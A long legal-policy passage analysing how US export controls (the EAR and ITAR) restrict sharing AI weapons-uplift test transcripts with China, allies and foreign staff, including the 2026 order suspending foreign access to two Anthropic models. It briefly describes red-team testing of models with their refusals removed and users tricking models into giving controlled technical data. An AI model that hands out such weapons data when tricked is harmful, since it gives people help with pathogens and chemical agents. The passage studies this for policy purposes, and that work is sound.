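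BIS also reviews applications for China under a separate policy on military use. It generally approves exports to civil users for civil purposes, but presumes denial if the export would make a material contribution to weapons systems. Among other factors, BIS considers whether the importing government has policies that steer civilian imports to military users, a description that fits China's program of "military-civil fusion". BIS can grant a license only if the application satisfies both policies.

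It is uncertain whether the Nipah application would succeed. Its stated purpose is civilian and defensive, and China has its own high-containment laboratories, so two paragraphs from a model might add little to what Chinese scientists know. But the State Department has repeatedly questioned China's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention in its annual reports. In any case, an agency in Beijing does not need production steps to act on a warning, so the developer would probably do better to delete them.

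Still, the EAR do not automatically bar such a transfer. BIS reviews applications of this kind for Russia under a policy of denial but has no such policy for China. The review policies are the department's own regulations, so an administration that wanted the exchange could approve a license or rewrite the policies without going to Congress. To share nuclear weapons data, it would have to ask Congress to change a law.

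The wait for a license may be the bigger difficulty. Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that it takes a month or more, which is slow for a warning about a model about to be released. They note that BIS can issue multiyear licenses for repeated transfers to named recipients, so the two governments could arrange permission before they need it.

The EAR also contain license exceptions, which let an exporter proceed without an individual license under set conditions. The most relevant is License Exception GOV. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, GOV allows exports of controlled technology to a foreign ministry or agency that is working with the United States or an allied government on counterproliferation or biodefense. The foreign government must use the technology for official, noncommercial purposes. A Chinese ministry could easily meet that last condition, but it would first need to be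 part of such a joint program. The new US-China dialogue on AI, which is for exchanging "views", seems too limited to qualify as one.

License Exception GOV has also long covered exports that a US agency makes to carry out a program with a foreign government, if the law authorizes the program and the president controls it by other means. This might suit an official exchange of test reports better, because a US agency would send them instead of a developer, but the exchange would still have to be part of a legally authorized program.

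### Allies and re-export

Test results are much easier to share with allies. The Australia Group consists of 42 countries and the European Union, according to BIS (2024), and its members control a common list of chemicals, biological agents and related technology. The developer can send its Nipah transcripts to the UK AI Security Institute without a license because Britain is a member.

Until December 2023, the United States required a license to send controlled pathogens and toxins, or the technology to make them, even to its allies (Federal Register, 2023). BIS's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) removed most of those requirements. They remain for ricin and saxitoxin, certain forms of which are on the Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest list. A transcript on producing ricin therefore still needs a license for every destination, "including Australia, Canada, and the United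 Kingdom".

US controls still apply to an item after an ally receives it. The EAR apply to "all U.S. origin items wherever located", and sending such an item from one foreign country to another is a re-export. The British institute would need the same US license to pass the Nipah production steps to Beijing that the developer would have needed to send them there directly. Without this rule, anyone could avoid the China controls by sending items through Britain.

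Showing the steps to a Chinese employee in London can also count as a re-export to China, much as showing them to a foreign colleague in California counts as an export. Exceptions cover regular employees who meet certain conditions, such as holding a security clearance from the host government or being screened by their employer. The screening includes checking for substantive contacts in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

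The rules are more complicated if the institute writes its own study and includes some of the American passages. If controlled American technology makes up no more than 25 percent of the value of the technology in the study, the institute can generally send it to China free of the EAR. For a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10 percent. Before relying on either limit, the institute must file a one-time report with BIS and keep a record of its calculation. The calculation can use market prices, comparable transactions or production costs. None of these is an obvious way to value two paragraphs of a model's output, so a lawyer might reasonably decide that it would be cheaper to rewrite the study without them.

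The institute could pass on the score alone without an American license, because the score is not "technology" under US export rules, though its contract with the developer might forbid this. British law applies separately, and compliance with one country's rules does not excuse a breach of the other's. Britain also controls the items on the Australia Group list, so passing on the production steps would probably require a British license too.

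### Weapons end uses and US persons

Under the EAR's "catch-all" rules, an exporter needs a license even for an item that is not on the control list if it knows the item will contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to certain missiles. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. An exporter cannot escape the rule by deliberately avoiding the facts. If a Chinese agency asked for the EAR99 parts of the Nipah transcripts and would not say who would read them, the developer would have to resolve its suspicions before sending anything.

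BIS can also inform a company, in some cases only orally, that a particular transfer carries a risk of weapons use and needs a license, even if the item would not normally need one. This lets the US government quickly stop an exchange by a private company, as long as the information is technology subject to the EAR.

A related rule forbids "US persons" to support the development, production or use of these weapons anywhere in the world without a license, whatever information is involved. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States, including a Chinese researcher visiting Stanford. CSET notes that the rule applies even when all the technology is foreign or published. Support includes any service that a US person knows "may assist or benefit" a prohibited activity.

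Read broadly, US controls on assisting in weapons design could cover testing an AI model for weapons capabilities. A biologist who gets a model to design a more dangerous virus has, in a sense, assisted in designing a weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues reject this reading, arguing that testers want to find out what a model can do so that the developer can block it, which is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. They concede that the law is unclear without guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and that the risk of prison could deter researchers. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for general authorizations covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear safety testing, citing export controls as one of the obstacles.

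Their argument is persuasive for running a test, because the rule concerns support for making or using weapons, and a test whose results are kept confidential helps nobody do either. Good intentions matter less once the results are shared. A US person who gave an answer key to a laboratory that he knew worked on biological weapons would be assisting it, even if he meant only to warn it about a model. It is hard to see how the rule could apply to a one-line warning sent to a civilian health or technology agency.

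The choice of recipient also matters because the US-person rule covers support for certain military-intelligence users, including in China. The rule applies to the act of helping, so it is the part of the EAR most likely to restrict sharing a test score alone, if the score went to one of those users. According to CSET, BIS has also had the power since December 2022 to extend such controls to support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service". China's Ministry of State Security would fit that description, so if Beijing put the ministry in charge of receiving AI warnings, American companies would have good reason to let the US government send them.

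### Penalties and official advice

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, anyone who willfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can impose civil penalties even for honest mistakes, up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also take away a company's right to export, which would hurt a developer with customers around the world far more than the fine.

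A developer unsure about a transcript can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an advisory opinion or a formal classification before sending it. BIS warns that exporters may not rely on either as a ruling that an item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A favorable answer also would not cover the State Department's separate rules on military information.

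## US controls on military technical data

Some passages in the Nipah report may fall under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) instead of the EAR. The ITAR cover military items and the know-how for making and using them. They affect far less of a typical test report than the EAR do, but they are much stricter toward rivals. BIS might license a controlled passage for a civilian agency in Beijing, but the State Department's policy is to refuse, and an act of Congress reinforces that policy.

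### Where the military rules begin

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) apply to items on the US Munitions List, which the State Department reserves for items that provide "a critical military or intelligence advantage" and for certain firearms. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) generally do not apply to items on the list.

Nipah virus as it occurs in nature is not on the Munitions List. The list's biological entries, whose wording dates largely from 2016, cover a small number of agents, including anthrax and smallpox, if a genetic modification would probably help them survive outdoors or defeat detection, immunity or treatment. They also cover any pathogen or toxin on the Commerce list that someone has processed so that it lasts longer, spreads better or escapes detection. The entries depend on what a change would probably do rather than on why someone made it,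 so a civilian scientist could create a Munitions List item without meaning to. This makes them a little wider than Bloomfield and colleagues' summary, which describes them as covering agents designed or modified for military purposes.

The Commerce Department controls most ingredients for chemical weapons, while the State Department controls the weapons themselves. The Munitions List includes nerve agents such as sarin, blister agents such as mustard gas, and a few precursors used in the final step of production. The 2025 revision added more nerve agents, according to Thomson Reuters.

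| What a passage explains | Rules that usually apply |
|---|---|
| Growing Nipah virus | EAR |
| Processing Nipah virus so that it spreads better | ITAR |
| Modifying anthrax to resist treatment | ITAR |
| Making thionyl chloride, a precursor | EAR |
| Making sarin | ITAR |
| Breaking into an ordinary company's network | The EAR, if either |

A developer that cannot tell which rules apply can ask the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" decision. The department decides case by case, consulting other agencies as needed. It considers an item's form, fit, function, performance capability and design history, criteria that suit hardware such as a radar better than text written by a language model.

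### What counts as technical data

Technical data is mainly information required to design, develop, make, operate, repair, test or modify a "defense article", the ITAR's term for an item on the Munitions List. As under the EAR, it makes no difference whether a person or a model wrote it.

The ITAR definition of technical data is wider than the EAR's in two ways that matter for transcripts. It includes information on operating an item, so advice on how to spread sarin can be technical data, whereas the main EAR entry for pathogens would not cover similar advice about an ordinary virus. The EAR also define "required" narrowly, which lets a lawyer set aside general laboratory methods, and the ITAR have no such definition. The ITAR exclude general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, but a passage that applies them to a weapon is harder to clear.

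A model's score on a sarin test does not show how to make or use sarin, so it is not technical data, and neither is a one-line finding. But the definition of technical data also includes classified information relating to a defense article, whether or not it would help anyone build one. The same score would therefore become technical data if a government laboratory classified it.

### The narrower exclusion for public information

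The ITAR do not control information in the "public domain", which they define by a list of channels. The main channels are bookstores and newsstands, subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, patents, conferences in the United States that the public can attend, and release approved by the responsible US agency. The list does not mention websites. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that information can therefore count as published under the EAR without being in the public domain under the ITAR.

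The exclusion for fundamental research is also narrower. It covers research at accredited American universities if scientists ordinarily publish the results. An AI company would struggle to use it, even for a study it meant to publish in full.

Whether publishing technical data frees it from export controls is disputed. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed definitions that would have covered the internet but would also have stated explicitly that publishers need approval first. The department never adopted that part, though it maintained that the existing rules already required approval. In 2013 it had told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its files for 3D-printed guns, which led to years of litigation over free speech. A developer that posted a model's sarin instructions online to escape the rules would be acting dangerously and probably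 illegally.

A model's answer does not enter the public domain just because anyone can use the model. As Just Security argues, the answer goes only to the person who asked for it. To clear a passage, a tester would have to find the same information in a book, a patent or another listed channel.

### When advice alone needs approval

The ITAR also control "defense services", which include helping a foreign person to design, make, test, modify or use a defense article, and giving military training or advice to foreign forces. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, these services require a license whether they are provided in the United States or abroad, and the exemptions for close allies are very narrow.

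Someone can perform a defense service using only public information. If an American tester tells a Chinese laboratory why a model's plan for a more persistent form of anthrax would fail, the tester has helped the laboratory develop a defense article, even if every fact in the explanation comes from a library book. Answering follow-up questions is therefore riskier than sharing the report itself, because an expert on a call may go from describing a test to correcting a weapon design without a lawyer present to intervene.

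Explaining how to run an uplift trial should not count as a defense service, since a commercial AI model is not on the Munitions List. It could count as one if the audience came from the Chinese military, because the definition also covers military training, whether or not it involves a particular weapon.

In July 2024 the State Department (2024) proposed a new definition of defense services. It would have added consulting and dropped the provision of technical data, which other parts of the ITAR already control. According to Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide*, it would also have mentioned "disabling" and "degradation" to make clear that cyber services that harm a military capability remain controlled. Under that wording, American testers who helped a foreign government turn a model's findings into an attack on a military network would risk violating the ITAR. A warning that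 a model can find flaws in ordinary office software would fall well outside that definition.

### Section 126.1 and the embargo on China

Whether a passage of technical data can be shared depends largely on the destination. Under section 126.1 of the ITAR, US policy is "to deny licenses and other approvals" for certain countries. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited exports, imports, and sales to or from certain countries* (2014) names China as an example of a country under a US arms embargo. Caltech's *DDTC Country Policies and Embargoes*, a university compliance page, also lists Russia, Iran and North Korea.

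The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited exports, imports, and sales to or from certain countries* (2022) requires a company to get approval before even proposing a transfer to a listed country. Giving the information to that country's embassy in Washington counts as a transfer. Anyone who learns of such a proposal must inform the State Department immediately. A developer should therefore talk to the department before offering Beijing transcripts that might contain technical data.

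In February 1990, eight months after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, Congress also suspended licenses for exporting defense articles to China, under section 902 of the Foreign Relations Authorization Act for fiscal years 1990 and 1991. The suspension lasts until the president reports to Congress either that China has made progress on political reform or that ending the suspension is in the national interest. Congress does not have to approve the report, and presidents have used the national-interest ground for individual exports. The statute covers defense articles, which include technical data under the ITAR, but it does not mention defense services. Advice that conveys no technical data may therefore fall only under section 126.1 of the ITAR.

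The State Department can set aside its own regulation fairly easily. It can make an exception when that serves the US government's interest. Under section 126.2, the deputy assistant secretary for defense trade controls can also temporarily suspend "any or all provisions" of the ITAR, according to an August rule (State Department, 2026). The department can also change the country list. It amended section 126.1 for Cambodia in November 2025, and on October 1, 2026, it removed Syria from the countries under a comprehensive policy of denial, according to *US revises defense trade policy toward Syria, ending blanket denial policy* (Hadawe, 2026). However, a licensed export of technical data to China requires the president's report even if the department makes an exception.

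This still leaves the executive branch more discretion than the Atomic Energy Act does. To share a passage on modified anthrax, a president would only need to sign a report and be willing to defend it.

### Transfers by the US government

Most ITAR exemptions, which allow exports without a license, do not apply to listed countries. The 2019 wording on LegalFix's *Prohibited exports, imports, and sales to or from certain countries* keeps three exemptions for them. The first covers personal protective gear and personal firearms, and the second covers foreign-owned military aircraft and ships and government arms sales. The third, section 126.4, covers transfers by or for the US government and is the only one with an obvious use in an exchange of test reports.

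The 1990 statute suspends the issuing of licenses, but a transfer under section 126.4 needs no license. On a plain reading, an American official could therefore give Chinese officials technical data that a company could not send them, and would not have to report it to Congress. However, the Arms Export Control Act, the law behind the ITAR, allows unlicensed government exports only for an agency's official use or for a foreign assistance or sales program authorized by law. A dialogue on AI is neither assistance nor a sale, so government lawyers would have to argue that giving weapons information to Chinese officials was an "official use", which usually means that the agency itself uses the item. They might accept that argument for an urgent warning, but it would be a weak basis for regular exchanges.

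The exemption would also be of little help to a developer acting alone. To rely on it, a company would at least need an agency to direct the transfer, and it would be safer for an official to send the data.

Sending the passage through an ally does not avoid the restrictions either. The ITAR require US approval before a foreign recipient passes technical data to another country. They have no equivalent of the EAR's 25 percent allowance, so a long British study would need approval even if only one paragraph were controlled. The British institute may also need a license to receive that paragraph. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents. The ITAR count a foreign employee's past citizenships as well as current ones, which complicates sharing inside a company.

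The rules can affect a report that came from China. Once technical data is in the United States, sending it out again is an export. The ITAR exempt the return of data to its source, but that exemption does not apply to listed countries. American testers who received Chinese transcripts with controlled passages could therefore need approval to send the same passages back with comments.

Willful violations carry the same maximum penalties as under the EAR. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, for sharing data from an Air Force drone project with Chinese and Iranian graduate students and taking some of it to China. He received a four-year sentence. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the Munitions List.

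### The Law Reform Institute's tests

A developer's transcripts may contain controlled technical data. The Law Reform Institute, whose president, Tim Schnabel, co-wrote the biosecurity article with Bloomfield, tested publicly available models from four leading American developers. It worked with an ITAR expert who had analyzed commodity jurisdiction requests for the State Department. They asked the models about several categories of the Munitions List and assessed whether the answers would probably qualify as technical data. According to Just Security, every model produced such information in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards.

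The institute describes this as a proof of concept rather than a full benchmark. Nobody built the items to check whether the answers were accurate. Accuracy matters legally because it is hard to argue that a wrong instruction is "required" to make anything. The institute keeps the categories secret to avoid helping people evade the rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included chemical or biological weapons. The result is modest, at one category out of several, and it rests on an expert's opinion rather than a State Department decision.

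Still, weapons testers push models much harder than the institute did, often with the models' refusals removed. They should expect transcripts about chemical agents or enhanced pathogens to contain some technical data, and should have someone check for it before sending the transcripts abroad.

### What this means for transcripts

Just Security argues that if a user in China gets technical data from a model already on the market, the developer is probably the exporter. Civil liability is strict, so the developer could be responsible even if the user tricked the model. The article notes that neither the State Department nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance on this. If its reading is right, a transcript containing technical data is evidence that the developer may already have broken the law. The company's lawyers would then have their own reasons not to show it to anyone, including the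 US government.

The rules may protect little if people in China can get the same answer from the American model or a Chinese one. The Export Administration Regulations have a procedure for relaxing controls on items that are available abroad, although Just Security doubts that it suits AI models. For now, if the rules prohibit sending an American model's answer to China, sending it remains illegal even when a Chinese model can give the same answer.

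The simplest solution is to cut the controlled passages. The remaining results would still be enough to warn China, which needs to know that a model gives serious help with modified anthrax but does not need to read that help. They would be much less useful for checking compliance with a shared limit. The passages controlled under the ITAR are likely to be the model's most dangerous answers, so China would have to take the American description of them on trust.

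### The rule changes of autumn 2026

On September 18, 2026, the State Department issued a final rule that clarifies the policy-of-denial provisions, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The new wording is worth checking before any transfer, but the rule cannot repeal the 1990 statute.

The department has also proposed a wider review of the Munitions List and its definitions and exemptions, with comments due by November 30. A regulatory tracker's summary, PolicyRisk's *State Department Rewrites Munitions List, Including Underwater Drone Rules*, says the department wants to concentrate on the most sensitive items, remove others and let more exports proceed without a license. Removing an item could help an exchange with China, because the 1990 suspension covers only what is on the list. However, the item would normally move to the EAR, and BIS also has a policy of denying licenses to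 export "600 series" items, which include many former munitions, to China.

In November the department announced plans to decide license applications within 50 days where practicable, instead of 60, and to create a general license that would approve some transfers in advance. A spokesman said the general license is for "some of America's most trusted partner governments", according to IANS's *US plans faster arms-export approvals, new license route for trusted partners* (2026). The department has not named those governments or said which items would qualify. If the license included biological and chemical technical data, American developers could share full transcripts with the UK AI Security Institute much more easily. China could not realistically qualify while the embargo lasts.

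## Foreign testers and access to American models

If a developer shows controlled information from a test report to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The rule limits who can work on an American weapons test, even when no one plans to share the results with Beijing. It also matters for joint testing, in which experts from a rival country would put their own questions to an American model, though the law there is less settled. In June 2026 the Commerce Department claimed that merely letting a foreigner use a model could require a license.

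### What counts as a release

A deemed export happens when someone "releases" controlled information to a foreign person in the United States. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the information must be controlled technology or source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The text that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes leaves out object code, the form that computers run. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the information must be technical data.

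Section 120.56 of the ITAR, which CustomsMobile reproduces online as *§ 120.56*, lists several ways to release technical data. Data is released when a foreign person learns it by inspecting a military item, when someone passes it to a foreign person in speech or writing, or when someone uses a password or key to let a foreign person see it unencrypted. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, gives demonstrations, briefings and site visits as examples. In an AI test, a release could be a shared screen, a message in the project's chat channel or a remark over lunch about which step the model got right.

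For a release to occur, the foreign person has to learn something. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* BIS added that "potential access" is not a release either, because it reveals nothing. A Chinese engineer who could open a folder of transcripts but never does has therefore received no technology under the EAR. A careful employer would still lock the folder, because it may have trouble proving that she never opened it.

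### Who is a foreign person

The deemed export rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders), or people with refugee or asylum status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that it covers almost everyone else, including students, researchers and diplomats. A work visa does not exempt someone. The ITAR definition in eCFR's *§ 120.63 Foreign person* refers to the same protected groups.

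The EAR treats the export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR treats it as going to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

Under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a scientist who was born in Shanghai and later became a British citizen is an export to Britain. Under the ITAR, showing her technical data is an export to both Britain and China, even if she gave up her Chinese citizenship years ago. The State Department has proposed counting only current citizenships and residencies. According to *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the department had decided from experience that former citizenship or residency should not automatically count. The ITAR still counted former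 citizenships in May 2025.

### A test team of three

Suppose a developer in San Francisco assigns three people to a biological weapons test: an American who runs the model, a British toxicologist, and a Chinese virologist on a work visa. The model produces correct, unpublished passages on how to make Nipah virus and the toxin ricin, and how to modify anthrax to resist treatment. The American wants to discuss the results with both colleagues.

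| What the American shows | To the Briton | To the Chinese national |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and thresholds | No license | No license |
| Work on harmless organisms | Usually no license | Usually no license |
| How to make Nipah virus | No license, because Britain is in the Australia Group | Commerce Department license |
| How to make ricin | Commerce Department license | Commerce Department license |
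| How to modify anthrax | State Department approval | State Department approval, which its policy is to refuse |

The deemed-export rule covers only releases to foreign persons, so a Chinese virologist can freely tell an American what she already knows. But she probably cannot use the model herself. If she asks it about Nipah and gets a useful answer, the developer may have exported technology to China, even if she is in the developer's own office.

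A change in her immigration status could change what she is allowed to read. If she received a green card, she could read everything that same day, including the anthrax passage. If she had instead become a permanent resident of Canada after leaving China, the EAR would treat her as Canadian, because the latest status generally governs, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. She could then read the Nipah passage without a license. Under the ITAR, showing her the anthrax passage would still count as an export to China, as would showing it to the British toxicologist if he had once been a Chinese citizen.

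The developer could apply for licenses or divide the work. The Chinese virologist might design the general method and test the model on harmless organisms while the American reads the dangerous passages. This works badly if the virologist is the only team member who can tell whether the Nipah answer is right. The developer could also limit the whole project to US persons. It should check employment law before limiting the project to US citizens, since the Justice Department has pursued employers that cited export controls to turn away green-card holders and refugees.

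### The case for a safe harbor

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the deemed-export rule makes safety tests slower or worse. Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign. They cite a recent paper in *Science*, by researchers at American, British and Swiss institutions, that exposed weaknesses in the screening of synthetic DNA orders and helped to fix them. Competition pushes developers to finish their tests within weeks, often sooner than a license would arrive. A developer may therefore have to delay its model, exclude the foreign experts or risk breaking the law. One round of testing might need several authorizations from two agencies with different criteria, and repairing the model's safeguards afterwards might need more.

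The difficulty is smaller than this suggests for colleagues from allied countries because, as Bloomfield et al. acknowledge, the EAR require few licenses for them. Two of the article's examples, a Canadian working on ricin and a Briton hearing about weaponized anthrax, involve subjects where the rules are unusually strict toward allies. A developer with a stable team could also apply for a multiyear license well before its next model is ready. The article gives no example of a company that delayed or narrowed a test because of the rule. Still, the ITAR problem is real even for a British expert, and a developer would most want expert help with the anthrax passage.

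Their remedy has two parts. The agencies would first issue guidance on which licenses to use, promise to answer test-related applications by a fixed deadline, and confirm that running a genuine test does not break the rule against supporting weapons work. They would then create a safe harbor, consisting of a license exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR. Approved organizations could work with foreign specialists without applying each time. Possible conditions include:

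- The specialists come from specified low-risk countries.
- The organization screens its staff and follows biosecurity procedures.
- It keeps records of its tests for the government to review.
- It submits to periodic audits.

The article favors similar changes for chemical, radiological and nuclear tests.

OpenAI had made a broader request a few weeks earlier. In a letter of October 27, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, urged the White House science office to have both agencies issue general authorizations for "exports" and "deemed exports" connected with AI safety work in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other sensitive fields. Alternatively, the agencies could confirm that such work needs no authorization. The letter mentions "vetted personnel" but does not limit their nationality or offer audits. The request is one of many in the letter for lighter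 regulation, most of them about electricity and construction, so it is only modest evidence that export rules have delayed particular tests.

It is unclear whether either agency has replied to OpenAI. Bloomfield and colleagues were still asking for guidance when they published their article on December 2. The general license that the State Department has announced is for trusted partner governments, not for companies that want to let their foreign staff read their transcripts.

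There is a good case for keeping some controls. A safety tester's job is to collect dangerous passages, and a correct one on modifying anthrax is equally dangerous whoever takes it home. An exemption for "safety work" with loose conditions would also tempt companies to label ordinary research that way. Bloomfield and colleagues add that the rule gives developers a reason to test at all. A company that may be liable if a foreign customer learns from its model how to make a pathogen has an interest in finding out beforehand whether that is possible.

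The safe harbor seems the better of the two proposals because its records and audits would let the government notice abuse. It would do little for an exchange with China, because no American agency is likely to call China low-risk. It would let the Briton on the team of three read the ricin and anthrax passages but would not help the Chinese virologist. OpenAI's version might include her if the company had vetted her, which is probably a reason for the agencies to resist it.

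### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Everyone on that team works for the developer, but in a joint test, outsiders use the model themselves. Until June 2026, most lawyers assumed that using a model over the internet was not an export.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) names the UK AI Security Institute among the organizations that tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

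On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell a particular company that a transaction now needs a license. They take effect at once, without the public notice and comment period that a new regulation usually requires. BIS had used them before to stop sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). This letter required a license before Anthropic exported or transferred either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in California.

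Officials had heard that Fable 5's safeguards might be weak. The letter described a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic thought the concern was exaggerated.

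*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two powers the department relied on. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis. But the section concerns named countries such as China and Russia, and it is hard to see how it justified requiring a license for a Canadian accountant.

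Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On June 18 members of Congress questioned the Commerce Department's reasoning in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), released by Rep. Liccardo's office. They called the order "a significant new application of export control authorities".

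On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under export controls, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved organizations as American, so the UK AI Security Institute was presumably not among them. Under the letters' terms, British government testers would have needed a license to keep using either model, even though Britain is among the countries that US export rules favor most.

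The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick announced that exports and deemed exports no longer needed a license. Anthropic restored access the next day. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the department based the withdrawal on the company's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on future releases. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

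In July, Rasser (2026) complained in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no "trusted, standardized process" for judging the security risks of such models. Foreign testers can therefore lose access in an evening, perhaps halfway through a test. An administration that favored a joint test could use the same discretion to help, since one letter from the Commerce Secretary was enough to clear a list of organizations and their foreign staff.

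Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government over the order on June 23 in the federal court in Washington, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Mayer Brown notes that the company has employees in Canada. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that it goes beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A week after Legion sued, the government withdrew the order, and courts often dismiss such cases as moot. Legion could reply that the department has kept the right to issue a similar order again. It is unclear whether the case is still active, and no ruling appears to have settled whether the order was lawful.

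### Is remote access an export?

The argument depends on what the user receives. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might want to control: the model's weights, the answers it gives, and access to the running model. Someone who receives the weights has the model itself and can copy it, so export law fits that case fairly well. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule. An ordinary user of Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets back an answer, but never receives the weights.

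For this reason, Harvard Law Review considers it a "considerable stretch" to call the exchange a release of the model's technology. BIS's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, support that view. In them, BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export so long as no technology or source code changed hands. Companies that sell software over the internet have relied on those opinions for years. Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. There would be little need for the bill if BIS already had that power. It was still pending at the end of June.

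The government's best reply is that a rival may be able to copy a model by using it. In a process called distillation, the rival sends the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of what makes a model valuable, the distinction between using it and receiving it can seem artificial. Export law has also covered more than physical goods for decades. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that the encryption disputes of the 1990s settled that the government can control software code, though it describes a model that anyone can query at any time as a new kind of case.

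Harvard Law Review answers the copying argument by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to something like the original source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not turn a chat with Fable into a deemed export. This is a good argument about the current text but a weaker one about policy, because distillation may be far more practical than reverse engineering.

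A second defense of the order is based on the models' answers. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could themselves be "technology" because they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. A user who reads an answer has clearly received it, so this defense avoids the difficulty over "release". But the June letter named the models and did not identify any category of dangerous answer. To defend a ban on all foreign use on this basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the controlled answers, and the two sides disagreed about that.

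Critics of the order also make a weak argument. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the EAR's exclusion for published software, since Fable 5 was widely available. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that users never receive the software. Anthropic had offered the public a service without releasing the program.

Under the law as it stood in June, the critics have the better case about ordinary use. Their case is strongest for foreign users inside the United States, where the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology", and Congress wrote the export laws mainly with possession in mind. Congress could change those laws, and BIS could try to do so by regulation,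 for instance by using its temporary category for newly controlled items, as Mayer Brown suggests. Such a regulation would probably face the same challenge in court.

CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that when American controls are too tight, foreign buyers turn to other suppliers, even inferior ones, and other countries develop substitutes. Foreign governments that lost access to American models would also lose the chance to check them for dangers.

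### How a rival could test an American model

Resolving the argument about remote access in the developer's favor would not be enough to permit a weapons test, because testers deliberately seek controlled information that an ordinary user may never see. If the developer let experts in Beijing remotely ask a model with its refusals removed how to produce Nipah virus, a successful answer might be an export of technology that needs a license. A failed answer would probably contain nothing controlled, but nobody can know the result beforehand, so the developer would have to get the license first. For questions about modified anthrax, it would face the State Department's policy of refusal.

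Inviting the Chinese experts to San Francisco would not help, because the deemed-export rule treats what they see there as an export to China. It could make things slightly worse, because a separate EAR rule against supporting weapons work applies to anyone in the United States. During the visit, the Chinese testers would be "US persons" under that rule while remaining foreign persons under the deemed-export rule.

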